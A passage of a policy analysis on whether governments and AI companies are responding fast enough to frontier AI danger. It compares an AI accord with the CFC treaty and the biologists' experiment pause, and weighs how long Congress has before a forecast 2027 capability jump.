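Supporters of Sinick's view can point to how quickly people reacted once the danger was visible. The staff letter, Amodei's essay and the accord all came within about two months of OpenAI's July incident. By comparison, governments took thirteen years to agree on CFCs, and the biologists took about a year to pause their experiments. Trump called the danger a hoax in mid-September, then announced joint guardrails with China in November. Phil Aroneanu, whose group campaigns for a halt to frontier AI, expects opposition to regulation to collapse suddenly because he thinks even the opponents know their position is untenable.

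The comparison with biology also supports the opposite view. The biologists stopped the experiments they were worried about, and their main funder then made safety rules a condition of its grants. The AI companies promised to check their own controls and kept releasing more capable models. Basu summarized the terms of the accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*."

The evidence so far fits the second interpretation better. Leaders have quickly taken steps that demanded little of them, such as statements, dialogues and audits that carry no penalty. They have not yet accepted a limit on how fast they improve AI, even though the heads of several leading companies say one is needed. The race models predict this behavior from developers who fear the danger but cannot rely on their rivals to accept the same limit. The American government is best placed to give them that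 assurance, but its president has refused.

That could change within months. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and the first models that could show whether a slowdown began in September should appear that year. If Amodei's estimate was right, AI able to direct swarms of agents across much of the internet could arrive between March and September 2027. Congress would have two to eight months before then to pass a bill, get the president to sign it or override a veto, and have the rules enforced.
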